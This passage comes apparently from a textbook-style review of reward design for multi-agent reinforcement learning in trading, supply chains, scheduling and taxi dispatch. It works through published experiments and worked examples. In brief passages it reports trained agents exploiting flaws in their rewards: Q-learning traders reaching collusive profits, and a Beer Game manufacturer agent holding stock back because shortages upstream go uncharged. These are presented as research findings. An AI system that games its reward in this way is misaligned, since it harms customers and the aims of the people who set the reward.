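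On any given day, there is a 35% chance that a random customer wants to buy and a 15% chance that an informed one does. At a selling price a, the random customers bring in a − 100 on average, and the informed ones cost 102 − a. A competitive market maker breaks even when

$$0.35\,(a - 100) = 0.15\,(102 - a)$$

which gives 100.6. By the same reasoning, the competitive buying price is 99.4.

The agents ended up selling at 102 and buying at 98. After 250,000 simulated days, the selling price was at least 102 in all 1,000 runs. At these prices, a market maker can't lose money and informed customers can't profit. Trade continues only because the model assumes that random customers accept any price.

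The agents are very unlikely to be colluding on these prices, because they have no memory of past prices and so can't retaliate. Guarino and colleagues also paired a single agent with a rival that always sold at 101 and bought at 99. The agent could have taken all the business and earned about 0.35 a day by quoting 100.95 and 99.05, but it quoted less attractive prices than its rival and earned nothing.

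The cause is the way the agent updates its table. Suppose its entry for a selling price of 101 is 0.2, and the learning rate is 0.1. Two sales in a row to informed customers, each at a loss of 1, lower the entry to 0.08 and then to −0.028. Prices of 102 or more never lose money, so their entries never fall below zero. Once the agent stops experimenting, it doesn't try 101 again and never discovers that the two losses were bad luck. An estimate that is too high does less harm, because the agent keeps using that price and soon corrects the estimate.

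With a learning rate of 0.01, it would take 19 losses to turn the same entry negative. In the simulations, this lower rate brought the average quotes only slightly closer together, to 101.76 and 98.24. At 0.001 the agents learned too slowly, and the selling price ended above 102. Making the agents experiment on at least half of all days brought the quotes to 100.92 and 99.07, but then half of their quotes were random.

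The method that worked also updated the entries for other prices, as Asker and colleagues did with sellers. The agents were given the rule that a customer who buys at 101 would also buy at 100.50, along with the best prices in the market. With the same reward and learning rate, the quotes settled at about 100.7 and 99.3 within 100,000 days. An agent of this kind also undercut the fixed-price rival and took all its business.

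Rewarding plain profit therefore made these Q-learners extremely cautious, but it led Spooner and colleagues' agents to hold large speculative positions. One likely reason is that Spooner's agents had to keep quoting fairly close to the mid-price, so they could not choose prices at which they would never lose money. A designer should check how cautious the learning method already makes the agent before adding a risk penalty.

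### Informed traders who hold back

The informed customers can be learning agents too. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated two Q-learning traders who know what an asset will be worth at the end of the period. Each chooses how much to buy or sell, and its reward is its trading profit:

$$r_i = (v - p)\,x_i$$

where v is the asset's value, p is the price and x is the agent's order. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders, including random ones from noise traders. The more the informed agents buy, the closer the price gets to the true value and the less they earn on each unit.

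Suppose the asset is worth 2, its average value is 1, and each unit of net buying raises the price by 0.002, roughly as in the main simulations. If each of the two traders makes its best reply to the other, each buys 167 units, the price is 1.67 and each earns about 56. If they act as a cartel, each buys 125 units, the price is 1.50 and each earns 62.5. Two firms face the same problem when they choose how much to produce.

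When there was little noise, the agents' profits rose about 75% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. These levels are close together, so the gain was only about 10%. Other investors were also worse off, because prices carried less information and the market became less liquid (less able to absorb random orders). The agents took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, depending on the setting.

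Dou and colleagues find two mechanisms behind the extra profit. The first requires prices that reveal what the other agent did. In the low-noise market, random orders had a standard deviation of 0.1 units, much smaller than the agents' own orders, and each agent remembered the last price and the last value. The researchers added a burst of random orders that moved the price as if someone had traded too aggressively. The agents didn't react when the burst equalled 0.25% of an agent's average order. At 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount at all three sizes, and less so in the period after that.

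This resembles a rule that starts a price war once the price crosses a threshold, but such a pattern is weak evidence of punishment, as it was for sellers in the Calvano experiment. In a second, more informative test, Dou and colleagues removed the last price from what the agents could see, and the extra profit disappeared. This shows that the agents need to see the last price to earn the extra profit, but it doesn't prove that fear of retaliation restrains them.

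The second mechanism appears when noise is high. An aggressive order loses a lot of money if noise traders push the price the same way. The agent then lowers its estimate of the order's value and stops using it, just as the market makers gave up on 101. Both agents therefore trade cautiously, which raises their profits. Extra profit was high when there was very little noise or a lot of it, and lower in between. According to an earlier draft by Dou and colleagues, when noise is high the extra profit comes mainly from noise traders, and when noise is low it comes mainly from investors who ignore news about the asset's value.

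Dou and colleagues call both mechanisms collusion, while Guarino and colleagues say that the high prices in their own study are not due to collusion. They disagree partly because of how the word is defined. Dou and colleagues count agents as colluding if they earn more than competitive profits and either could gain in the short term by departing from its usual behaviour at the other's expense. The market makers at 102 and 98 would meet this definition, since either could nearly double its profit by undercutting the other by one step. The cause matters more to a regulator than the label, because hiding past prices would disrupt the first mechanism but not the second.

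The market makers in the study by Guarino and colleagues quoted 102 in one experiment and 100.7 in another, with the same reward in both. The quotes differed because of the learning method and the market information that went with it. In the low-noise trading market, results differed because of what the agents could remember. Neither Guarino and colleagues nor Dou and colleagues varied the reward. Wang and colleagues did, and their purely hostile agent narrowed spreads considerably.

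The earlier draft by Dou and colleagues argues that traders are unlikely to switch to better software, since their rivals would copy them and everyone's profits would fall. This seems too optimistic from the traders' point of view, because the first to switch keeps the extra profit until the others catch up. In the Guarino experiment, the better market maker took every trade from its fixed-price rival.

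More competitors may not help if nobody switches. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can work well with naive traders if their mistakes are independent, but that agents with similar training may all make the same mistakes. Guarino and colleagues prove that, without experimentation, any number of their basic Q-learners will eventually stop selling below 102. An exchange that recruited ten more market makers with this software would still have a spread of at least 4.

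## Retailers and factories deciding how much stock to order

A shop loses sales when it runs out of stock and pays for extra storage when it orders too much. The shop's orders are also its supplier's demand, so a bad order at one end of a supply chain can cause a shortage or a surplus at the other. A retailer and its supplier each seek their own profit, though they aren't rivals like the sellers and bidders in the earlier cases.

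Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026), in *Sharing is caring*, trained two agents, a retailer and a factory, in a chain of this kind. Each day, the retailer orders up to 20 units of a product from the factory, which orders up to 20 from an outside supplier. Each agent learns separately with soft actor-critic and normally sees only its own stock and the demand it faces. A run lasts at most 30 days. Customers want about 10 units a day in the high-demand version and about 2 in the low-demand version.

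Write D for customer demand, Q for the retailer's order, P for the factory's order, and I and J for the retailer's and the factory's stock. The rewards on day t are

$$r_t^{\text{retailer}} = 6D_{t-1} - 6Q_t - 0.2I_t - 140\max(D_t - I_t, 0) - \max(I_t - 20, 0)$$

$$r_t^{\text{factory}} = 6Q_{t-1} - 0.2P_t - 0.2J_t - 70\max(Q_t - J_t, 0) - \max(J_t - 60, 0)$$

Each formula has terms for sales income, purchases, storage, a penalty for every unit the agent is short, and a penalty for every unit of stock above a limit.

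### The price between the two agents

Suppose customers want 10 units every day. The retailer has 14 in stock and orders 10, and the factory has 28 in stock and orders 10. The retailer's reward is 60 − 60 − 2.8 = −2.8, and the factory's is 60 − 2 − 5.6 = 52.4. The retailer buys at 6 and sells at 6, so it can't make a profit. If the factory charged 3 instead, the retailer would get 27.2 and the factory 22.4, but their combined reward would still be 49.6.

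The factory receives each payment one day after the retailer makes it. Over a whole run, the retailer's payments and the factory's receipts cancel, except for the order placed just before the run and the one placed on its last day.

The price still affects what each agent does. When the retailer places its last useful order, any leftover stock will be worthless to it. One more unit costs the retailer 6 to buy and 0.2 to store, and saves 140 if a customer wants it, so the unit is worth ordering only if the chance of needing it is above 6.2/140, or 4.4%. With high demand, the retailer would aim for a stock of 16. For the chain as a whole, the same unit costs 0.2 to buy and 0.2 to store, so the required chance is only 0.3%, and the best stock is 20. At a lower internal price, the retailer would choose a stock closer to 20.

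The penalties matter even more, and the designers set them by judgement. Earlier in the run, leftover stock replaces a later purchase, so an extra unit costs the retailer little more than its storage. It is worth holding if the chance of needing it is above 0.2/140, or 0.14%, so the retailer again maximises its reward by holding about 20 units. *EnterpriseBench* (2026), which tests language models on business decisions, includes a supply-chain game with a storage cost of 0.5 and a shortage cost of 1. With those numbers in the same formula, the retailer would instead maximise its reward by holding only 10 units and running short on about 42% of days.

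*MIRACL* (Rachman, Tingey and colleagues, 2026) keeps profit, emissions and unequal service as separate rewards and trains agents for many different weightings of them. Someone still has to choose a weighting, but can do so after seeing the results.

### Penalties for the other agent's shortages

Wang, Wang and Sobey also tried a reward with cross-penalties, in which the retailer lost 10 for every unit the factory was short and the factory lost 20 for every unit the retailer was short. Each agent bore a seventh of the other's shortage penalty, so λ in the general formula was 1/7 for shortages and 0 for everything else. Wang and colleagues consider profit-sharing unrealistic for most companies, but argue that a shortage anywhere in the chain harms everyone's reputation.

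They combined both rewards with different kinds of data sharing. The factory could report its true stock, a random false figure or nothing. These are the average results of ten runs with low demand, after removing the cross-penalties so that the rows are comparable:

| Reward and data | Factory | Retailer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit, no data | 43 | −95 | −52 |
| Own profit, true stock | 72 | −191 | −119 |
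| Cross-penalties, no data | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Cross-penalties, true stock | 110 | −88 | 22 |

The cross-penalties alone raised the total by 60. Truthful data alone lowered it by 67, and adding truthful data to the cross-penalties raised it by only 14 more. With false data, the total was about −145 under either reward.

The model's rules may explain why the data helped only in combination with the cross-penalty. Under the rules as printed, the retailer receives its whole order even when the factory is short of stock. A retailer rewarded only for its own profit therefore has no use for the factory's stock figure and has to learn to ignore it. With the cross-penalty, the retailer loses 10 for every unit it orders beyond the factory's stock, so the figure becomes useful. The factory's cross-penalty makes less sense under these rules, because the factory can't prevent the retailer's shortages by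 holding more stock.

With high demand, the cross-penalties lowered the total from 1,323 to 1,262 without data, and from 1,317 to 1,195 with truthful data. The best total, 1,335, came from own-profit rewards and false data. That is less than 1% above the 1,323 reached without data, and the difference could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that high demand forces both agents to keep large stocks, which leaves little room for a better strategy.

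When the factory could choose each day whether to report the truth, a false figure or nothing, it didn't settle on the most profitable option. With low demand and own-profit rewards, it lied 40% of the time, although lying was the least profitable option. Wang and colleagues compare this to the "madman" strategy of confusing an opponent. A simpler explanation is that the factory never learned which option was best.

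In the low-demand market, the reward was a bigger obstacle than the lack of information, but the learning itself was probably a bigger obstacle than either. Customers pay about 360 over 30 days. If both agents refilled their stock to six units every day, storage would cost about 72 and purchases 12, and shortages would be very rare. The chain would earn about 270 using only information each agent already has, whereas the best pair of trained agents earned 22.

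*Collaborating in a competitive world* (Wang, Wang and Sobey, 2025) had tried heavier cross-penalties, in which each agent bore the full cost of the other's shortages. The agents, which also set prices, changed their behaviour little. The same study reports that a single policy controlling both stages earned 2,385 with low demand, over ten times as much as separate agents. That figure can't be the chain's profit under the printed formulas, because customers who buy two units a day at no more than 6 each pay at most about 360 in 30 days. The comparison is therefore not strong evidence for central control.

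### The Beer Game

Business schools have long taught these problems with the Beer Game, which grew out of Jay Forrester's work on industrial systems. Four players run a retailer, a warehouse, a distributor and a manufacturer. Each player orders from the next one up the chain, and it typically takes about two weeks for an order to get there and another two for the delivery to come back. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. They try to minimise the total cost of storage and shortages across the chain.

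Small changes in demand grow as they move up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect. Suppose every stage wants to hold one week's orders in stock, and customers who used to buy 4 crates a week start buying 5. The retailer orders 6 crates, 5 to replace what it sold and 1 to raise its stock. The orders reaching the warehouse rise from 4 to 6, so it orders 8. The distributor then orders 12 and the manufacturer makes 20. The next week customers buy 5 again, and the retailer orders 5. The orders reaching the warehouse have now fallen from 6 to 5, so it orders 4. The distributor orders nothing and the manufacturer makes nothing.

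This example leaves out delays, which make the swings worse. Hau Lee and his co-authors traced the swings to forecasting, ordering in batches, rationing and price changes. According to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue removed all four causes and the swings remained, partly because players didn't fully account for goods they had already ordered. Language-model agents make the same mistake.

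John Sterman turned this human behaviour into a formula in 1989. In one version, a player orders what its customer just ordered, plus half of any shortfall in its stock, plus a fifth of any shortfall in goods on order. A player who is 10 units short orders 5 extra. The next week, it subtracts only 1 for those 5 units on order, so it orders another 4 extra. If deliveries take a total of four weeks, it will have ordered nearly 15 extra units before the first ones arrive.

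### Correcting the reward after the game

Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, trained an agent to take one of the four seats. In their basic version, every stage pays 2 a week for each unit in stock, but only the retailer pays for shortages. An agent in any other seat that minimised its own cost would therefore order nothing, and the retailer would soon have nothing to sell.

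Their solution was to correct the agent's recorded costs after each game. Let c be the agent's cost in a given week, c̄ its average weekly cost over the game and C̄ the average weekly cost of the whole chain. Every weekly cost in the agent's memory then becomes

$$c_{i,t} \leftarrow c_{i,t} + \frac{\beta_i}{3}\left(\bar{C} - \bar{c}_i\right)$$

The term in brackets is the cost of the other three stages. With β = 3, the agent bears the whole chain's cost, as it would with a joint reward. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues tried values from 5 to 200. Values of about 40 to 50 worked best for the retailer, and they give the other stages' costs roughly 15 times the weight of its own.

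They attribute this to the size of the costs. In a well-run chain, the retailer bears 2.01 of the total weekly cost of 2.07, so the other stages' costs have little effect unless the correction multiplies them. Smaller values of β worked better further up the chain. The agent neglected its own costs if β was too large and everyone else's if it was too small. They found no simple rule for choosing β and had to use trial and error. The correction is also identical for every week of a game, so the agent can't use it to tell which order raised costs.

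When the other three seats followed the best known rule, the chain's cost was on average only 2.3% higher with the agent than without it. That rule is a base-stock policy: order enough to bring stock plus goods on order, minus unfilled orders, back to a fixed level. The agent was more useful beside partners that followed Sterman's formula. With four such players, the chain cost 45.1 a week. Replacing one of them gave these weekly costs for the whole chain:

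| Seat replaced | With a base-stock player | With the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 36.5 | 35.1 |
| Warehouse | 33.3 | 25.7 |
| Distributor | 33.0 | 18.3 |
| Manufacturer | 31.5 | 6.6 |

The manufacturer's result comes partly from how the reward counts costs. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues note that the agent exploited the fact that only the retailer is charged for shortages. Its partners order too much, so a manufacturer that holds goods back can stop them from filling their warehouses. A real manufacturer that kept its customers waiting might lose them, but this reward doesn't include that cost.

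In three harder versions with larger swings in demand, the agent again played with partners that followed Sterman's formula. Its chain's costs were about a third lower on average than with a base-stock player in its place. With partners that ordered at random, the agent did better than the base-stock player in two versions and worse in one. None of these partners were people or learning agents.

Finding good settings for the basic game required training 140 versions of the agent, which took almost eleven months of processor time. Reusing part of a trained network for a new seat or a new set of costs cut that time about seventeenfold.

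### Several learners in the same chain

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues left games with several learners for later work. In *Iterative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegner, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained several agents by updating one at a time while holding the others fixed. This reduces the moving target problem, and the method consistently beat a base-stock rule in their tests.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put the language model Qwen-3 4B in all four roles. Without training, its total cost over 25 weeks averaged 1,585, 77% less than that of student teams. They then trained it by simulating a group of games and reinforcing the orders that led to lower costs than the group's average.

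They compared four ways to reward an order. The reward was based on the cost of either the whole chain or only the stage that placed the order, counted either over the whole game or only from that week on. The best reward used the stage's own cost from that week on. With this reward and a single model trained on the experience of all four stages, the average cost fell to 952.

When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They conclude that local objectives don't produce coordination, but the shared model that cut costs to 952 also learned from each stage's own cost, so the reward can't explain the difference. The difference probably comes from pooling experience across stages. The shared model learned from four times as many orders per game, and the separate models each had to adapt to three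 others that were changing in different ways.

Rewarding each stage for lowering its own costs could work here because every stage paid for its unfilled orders as well as its stock. In the game that Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues used, the same reward would have led three of the four stages to order nothing.

Much of the improvement was also possible without a reward. When Long and colleagues capped each untrained agent's spending, average cost fell by 22% and the worst of 30 games cost 45% less. A cap like this stops an agent from over-ordering after a shortage, but someone has to set it high enough to cover a real rise in demand.

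### One owner or separate firms

If one company owns the whole chain, it can give every agent a joint reward based on the company's total profit. Internal prices then don't matter, because one agent's payment is another's income and the two cancel in the total. The owner may still prefer separate rewards to make learning easier. In that case, it can choose internal prices and penalties that lead each agent to increase total profit.

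If the retailer and factory are separate firms, each needs a reason to agree to a change in rewards. In the low-demand market, the cross-penalties without data raised the retailer's result by 98 and lowered the factory's by 38. The factory's owner would refuse them unless the retailer paid at least 38 per run in compensation. The retailer could afford that but would have no way to check whether the factory had changed its agent's reward.

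A contract can solve this by changing the payments instead. If the factory has to pay the retailer for late deliveries, those payments reduce the factory's profit, so an agent rewarded with that profit takes them into account. Each firm can also check an invoice more easily than it can check the other firm's agent code.

Payments can also correct the prices that separate firms charge. Suppose a factory makes each unit of a product for 2, and a retailer sells 10 − p units at a price of p. A single owner of both firms would charge 6, sell 4 units and earn 16. If the firms are separate, the factory does best by charging the retailer 6, and the retailer then charges customers 8. The retailer sells only 2 units, so the factory earns 8 and the retailer earns 4. Each firm adds its own margin without counting the sales the other loses as a result, a problem economists call double marginalisation.

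Now suppose the factory charges only 1 per unit but takes half of the retailer's sales income. The retailer earns

$$\frac{p}{2}(10-p) - (10-p) = \frac{1}{2}(p-2)(10-p)$$

which is exactly half of the chain's profit. It therefore charges 6, and each firm earns 8. The contract has turned an own-profit reward into a share of a joint reward without anyone touching the agent. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, lists revenue sharing among many such contracts, along with buy-back agreements and quantity discounts. It calls a contract Pareto improving if it makes at least one firm better off and none worse off, as this one does.

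Customers gain too, since the price falls from 8 to 6. A joint reward raises prices when rivals share it, but it can lower them when a retailer shares it with its only supplier. *MANGO Arena* (2026), a supply-chain test for language-model agents, has a similar distinction in its rules. Sharing information to steady orders counts as cooperation, while side deals that hurt customers count as collusion.

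A contract for stock levels works in much the same way. Suppose storing a unit costs the retailer 2 and the supplier 1, and each unit a customer has to wait for costs the chain 9, which the two firms split equally. The retailer weighs a storage cost of 2 against a shortage cost of 4.5, so it stocks enough to meet demand on 69% of days. For the chain, moving a unit from the supplier to the retailer adds 1 in storage if nobody buys it, and saves 9 in shortage cost and 1 in supplier storage if somebody does. The chain therefore does best when the retailer can meet demand on 91% of days. If the supplier always delivers, the retailer will choose that level once the contract raises its shortage cost from 4.5 to 20 per unit. The supplier needs its own penalty for failing to deliver, or it might profit from the retailer's shortages.

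*No-Regret Learning in Two-Echelon Supply Chain with Unknown Demand Distribution* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves that a contract with the right payments between a retailer and a supplier can lead both to the stock levels that are best for the chain, even when neither knows the pattern of demand at the start. Each firm learns to minimise its own costs, and the supplier sees only the retailer's orders. By the proven rates, halving the remaining error takes about four times as many rounds for the retailer and sixteen times as many for the supplier. The proof relies on learning methods designed for this problem, which change their stock targets only rarely so that the retailer's orders stay close to what customers are buying. It doesn't cover two ordinary Q-learners with the same contract.

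## Jobs and workers competing for capacity inside one organisation

Departments of one company often share scarce capacity, such as processor time, loading docks or vehicles. One owner writes the rewards for all the departments' agents, so the departments don't need a contract like the one between a retailer and its supplier. The owner still has to decide how to reward an agent for using capacity that another agent needs.

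Kölle, Rietdorf and Schmid (2022), in *Decentralized scheduling through an adaptive, trading-based multi-agent system*, simulated computing jobs that compete for processor cores. Each agent manages three jobs at a time. Every job has a length and a priority, and an agent that finishes a job receives a reward equal to the job's priority. A built-in auctioneer gives idle cores to the highest bidder. An agent can also offer to buy a core that another agent is using, and that agent can accept or refuse.

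The system records the payments promised for each core and settles them only when a job on that core finishes. Suppose A is using a core. B promises A 3 points for it and starts a job worth 4. Before that job ends, C promises B 5 points and starts a job worth 8. When C's job finishes, C receives 8 points and pays B 5, and B pays A 3. Ignoring A's bid to the auctioneer, A and C end up with 3 points each and B with 2, so the payments only divide the 8-point reward for the finished job.

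Agents earn a separate reward for making offers. As soon as another agent accepts an offer, the buyer receives a reward equal to the job's full priority, which isn't deducted from any agent's reward. This encourages agents to trade, but if a displaced job can return to the queue, two agents could in principle collect the reward repeatedly by passing a core back and forth.

In the main test, long routine jobs kept blocking the cores while short urgent ones arrived now and then. The auctioneer served jobs in order of arrival but put urgent ones first. Over ten runs, adding trading significantly reduced the time urgent jobs spent in the system, relative to their length, compared with the auctioneer alone.

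The auctioneer was a weak baseline for central scheduling because it could only assign idle cores, while a trade could free a busy one. A central scheduler that could interrupt routine jobs might have done just as well without any learning. Routine jobs presumably waited longer once urgent ones could take their cores.

### Rewards for setting prices

At first the price of a core was fixed at the priority of the buyer's job. Kölle and colleagues then gave each agent an extra neural network to set prices and tried two rewards for it. For a job with priority p and an accepted offer at price x, these were

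$$r^{\text{commercial}} = \begin{cases} p - x & \text{if } x \neq p \\ 0.5 & \text{if } x = p \end{cases} \qquad r^{\text{non-commercial}} = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } x \le p \\ p - x & \text{if } x > p \end{cases}$$

For a job with a priority of 4, raising the price from 2 to 4 cuts the commercial reward from 2 points to 0.5 but leaves the non-commercial reward at 4. The commercial price-setter therefore looks for the lowest price that the seller will accept, while the non-commercial one can raise its price to 4 without losing points.

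When six jobs of priority 5 competed for two cores, the price rose to 5 under both rewards. With four cores, the price settled well below 5 under the commercial reward but still rose to 5 under the non-commercial one. Only the commercial price would help the owner judge whether buying more cores was worthwhile.

When jobs had priorities of 2, 4 and 8, the non-commercial reward produced a wider spread of prices than the commercial reward, and the most urgent jobs finished sooner.

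Both versions rely on correct priorities, and a department that could set its own would have an incentive to mark all of its jobs as urgent.

### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

With trading, an agent takes account of others only when they make it an offer, whereas a difference reward includes the agent's effect on them.

Suppose three workers each choose between two loading docks. Dock A handles 6 pallets an hour with one worker, 9 with two and only 7 with three, because the workers get in each other's way. Each worker at dock B handles 2 pallets an hour.

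| Workers at A | Workers at B | Total output | Equal share of A's output | Difference made by each worker at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 2.33 | −2 |

If each worker gets an equal share of its dock's output, the third worker prefers 2.33 at A to 2 at B. All three choose A, and total output is 7. If each worker instead gets the difference it makes to output, the third would get −2 at A, so it chooses B. The second still prefers A, where it gets 3. With two workers at A and one at B, total output is 11, the highest possible.

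Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, define this reward for agent i as

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

where z is what all the agents do, G is the group's result, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation with agent i's action removed. They call it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as if he had never been born.

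The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does. If i switches to an action that raises the group's result by 4, its own reward also rises by 4, and it can't gain from any switch that harms the group. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* makes the same point about any subtracted term that the agent's action can't change.

If nothing is subtracted, each worker receives the joint reward, which passes the same test. Three workers rewarded with the total output would also end up with two at A and one at B. The subtraction matters in larger groups because it removes noise. Suppose the company has fifty such pairs of docks and the workers are still choosing at random. One worker's choice changes the company's output by at most 4 pallets, while the other 49 pairs make it vary with a standard deviation of about 13. The difference reward cancels out the output of those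 49 pairs.

Wolpert and colleagues tested this with 168 independent learners that each chose one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night with x guests was worth x·e^(−x/6) in total, which is highest with six guests. These are typical results after 2,000 weeks:

| Reward | Guests per night | Total value per week |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the night's value | about 24 every night | 3.25 |
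| Joint reward | uneven | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | 6 on six nights, 132 on the seventh | 13.05 |

With the difference reward, 132 agents attended one badly overcrowded night, which let the other six nights go well. An agent on the crowded night receives almost exactly zero, but would receive about −0.03 if it moved to one of the good nights. The joint reward eventually led to the same result, but took 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long.

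The equal shares add up to the group's total, but an agent can still increase its own share while reducing that total, and here every agent did. Difference rewards need not add up to the total. At the docks they come to 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 when output is 11. That gap would matter if the rewards were wages, but it doesn't matter when they are used only to train a program.

### Charging for harm to others

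Auction theory has a payment rule with the same structure, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. As Ng and colleagues explain, each participant reports what every possible outcome is worth to it, and the organiser picks the outcome with the highest total value. Each participant then pays for the harm it does to the others, which is the most they could have had without it, minus what they get with it. After paying, participant i is left with

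$$u_i = \sum_j v_j(a^*) - \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b)$$

where v is a participant's value for an outcome, a* is the chosen outcome and b is any outcome that could have been chosen without i. This is again the group's total minus a term that i can't influence.

Suppose three departments each want one of two processor cores, and their jobs are worth 8, 4 and 2. The first two departments get the cores, and each pays 2, the value of the job it kept out. If the third department claims that its job is worth 5, it gets a core but pays 4 for displacing the second department's job, so it loses 2. Departments therefore have no reason to mark every job as urgent. With a single item, this rule is the second-price auction.

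The two approaches differ in how they calculate what the group would produce without the agent. At the docks, the difference reward removes one worker from A and leaves the others where they are. Output falls from 11 to 8, so that worker's reward is 3. The auction rule lets the organiser reassign the others. Two workers can produce 9 if both go to A, so each of the three workers would receive 11 − 9 = 2. Both approaches lead each worker to do what is best for the group.

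Honest reporting is guaranteed to be an agent's best strategy only in a single auction. If an owner auctions processor time every minute, its agents could learn to understate their demand, as the refineries did when they bid for permits.

### What the owner has to know

A difference reward is calculated from the group result, G, so any flaw in G carries over to the reward. If G counts pallets moved but leaves out damaged goods, the reward will encourage every worker to move more pallets, even when this damages more goods.

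Someone also has to estimate what would have happened without each agent. Wolpert and colleagues simplify this by removing only the agent and whatever its action affects, without predicting how anyone else would have responded. Calculating a guest's reward at the bar requires only the formula and the attendance on the night that guest attends. This can take less communication than a joint reward. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that a joint reward in a large data network requires telling every router the throughput of the whole network at each step.

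The estimate is harder when an action has lasting effects. If a truck loaded badly in the morning delays three others in the afternoon, the owner has to know which delays to remove. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues' correction in the Beer Game and Alibaba's sharing of rewards by bid both avoid this estimate, but neither isolates each agent's contribution.

Even a perfect difference reward measures only the effect of one agent's choice, with the others' choices held fixed. Suppose the company opens dock C, where two workers together can handle 20 pallets but one alone can handle none. Two workers at C and one at A would handle 26 pallets in total. But starting from two at A and one at B, any worker who moves to C alone gives up its reward and gets nothing, so output can stay at 11 pallets.

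### Dispatching taxis

*Global Rewards in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems* (Hoppe, Enders and colleagues, 2023) compared individual and group rewards on a larger problem. The simulated company runs a driverless fleet in Manhattan, with requests replayed from New York taxi trips in 2015. Every minute, the company accepts or rejects new requests. Each possible pairing of a vehicle and a request has its own agent, which decides whether the vehicle should take the request. A central program then picks the best set of pairings.

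With individual rewards, an agent receives the profit from its trip if the pairing goes ahead and zero otherwise. *Hybrid Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems* (2022) notes that these rewards add up to the company's profit. But as with the equal shares at the docks, an agent that maximises its own reward doesn't necessarily maximise the company's profit. A profitable trip to an area full of idle taxis can leave the company without a vehicle where the next customers are waiting.

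For the group version, a neural network learned to estimate the whole company's long-run profit. Each agent's reward compared the estimate for its chosen action with an average of the estimates for accepting and rejecting. Training started with individual rewards and gradually shifted to the group reward. The table shows the average change in the company's profit over the test days.

| Setting | Compared with individual rewards | Compared with accepting every profitable request in order |
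|---|---|---|
| 5 zones, 15 vehicles | +0.5% | +2.5% |
| 11 zones, 6 vehicles | −0.2% | +2.8% |
| 11 zones, 18 vehicles | +0.2% | +2.8% |
| 11 zones, 24 vehicles | +1.9% | +3.5% |
| 38 zones, 100 vehicles | +0.6% | +2.4% |

The gain over individual rewards was statistically clear in the last two settings and borderline in the first. It reached 6% on single days. In four of the five settings, learning with individual rewards accounted for most of the improvement over the simple rule. The group reward adds little when taxis are nearly always busy or nearly always available, because there are few real choices.

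With 24 vehicles, the group reward cut the company's rejection rate for profitable requests from 17.6% to 15.5%. The rate fell more for trips to zones without taxis (from 16.4% to 13.6%) than for trips to zones with more than two (from 20.2% to 18.5%), so the fleet was better spread across the city.

Rawat describes a learning dispatcher in live use that raised drivers' income by 1.3% in a two-week test across five cities, with no gain or a slight loss in the smallest markets. An overall gain of this size is typical of the industry. The test compared the dispatcher with the existing system and did not compare different rewards.

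Group rewards were much harder to learn from. With 18 or 24 vehicles, training on the plain joint reward failed for a third of the random seeds, and so did training on the counterfactual reward from the start. With 100 vehicles, both failed every time, as did a fixed mixture of individual and joint rewards. But difference rewards worked well with 168 agents in the bar experiment, probably because Wolpert and colleagues could calculate each agent's effect from a known formula. The taxi company has no such formula, so its network has to learn each agent's effect from the total profit, which contains all the noise that the subtraction was supposed to remove.

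In *Partially Observable Learning for Multi-Platform Dispatch Optimization*, Yao and Luo (2026) avoid part of this problem by calculating the difference from a planned route. Their agents, one for each district of each delivery platform, assign food orders to couriers. An agent's reward includes the change in the value of on-time orders on the courier's route, plus a weighted difference between that route and the same route without the agent's order. This helps when agents for two districts assign orders to the same courier in the same round and one of those orders makes others late.

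In simulations based on data from the Chinese platform Meituan, the method's revenue ranged from 5.5% below to 9.5% above that of the best competing method. The methods also differed in how they processed information about couriers, so these differences in revenue can't be attributed to the reward alone. In the largest simulation, splitting the same orders between two platforms with no access to each other's orders reduced total revenue by 22%. A platform can reward its agents only for their effect on the orders it has access to.

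### Learning the reward from comparisons

An owner who can't write down the group's goal may still recognise good work. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, give each agent a teacher who watches two short recordings and picks the one in which the agent contributed more to the team. A neural network then learns a reward that explains these choices. If R₀ and R₁ are the total learned rewards in the two recordings, the predicted chance that the teacher prefers the second is

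$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_0} + e^{R_1}}$$

With totals of 2 and 3, for example, the chance is 73%. The system trains the agents on the sum of the rewards learned from all the teachers.

One test simulated a phone factory with three stages: mounting components, assembly and testing. An agent at each stage chose a low, medium or high speed. Faster work used more energy and could overfill the next stage's queue. The agents ended up performing about as well as agents trained on a hand-written reward, which gave 0.5 for each finished phone and subtracted penalties for overflowing queues and energy use.

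The teachers in this test were programmed rules, not people. The rule for the first stage already included a penalty for overfilling the assembly queue, so whoever wrote it knew how one stage could harm the next. At each round of feedback, a teacher had to judge 300 pairs of recordings. The experiment shows that agents can recover a good reward from consistent comparisons, but it does not show that factory supervisors would provide such comparisons.

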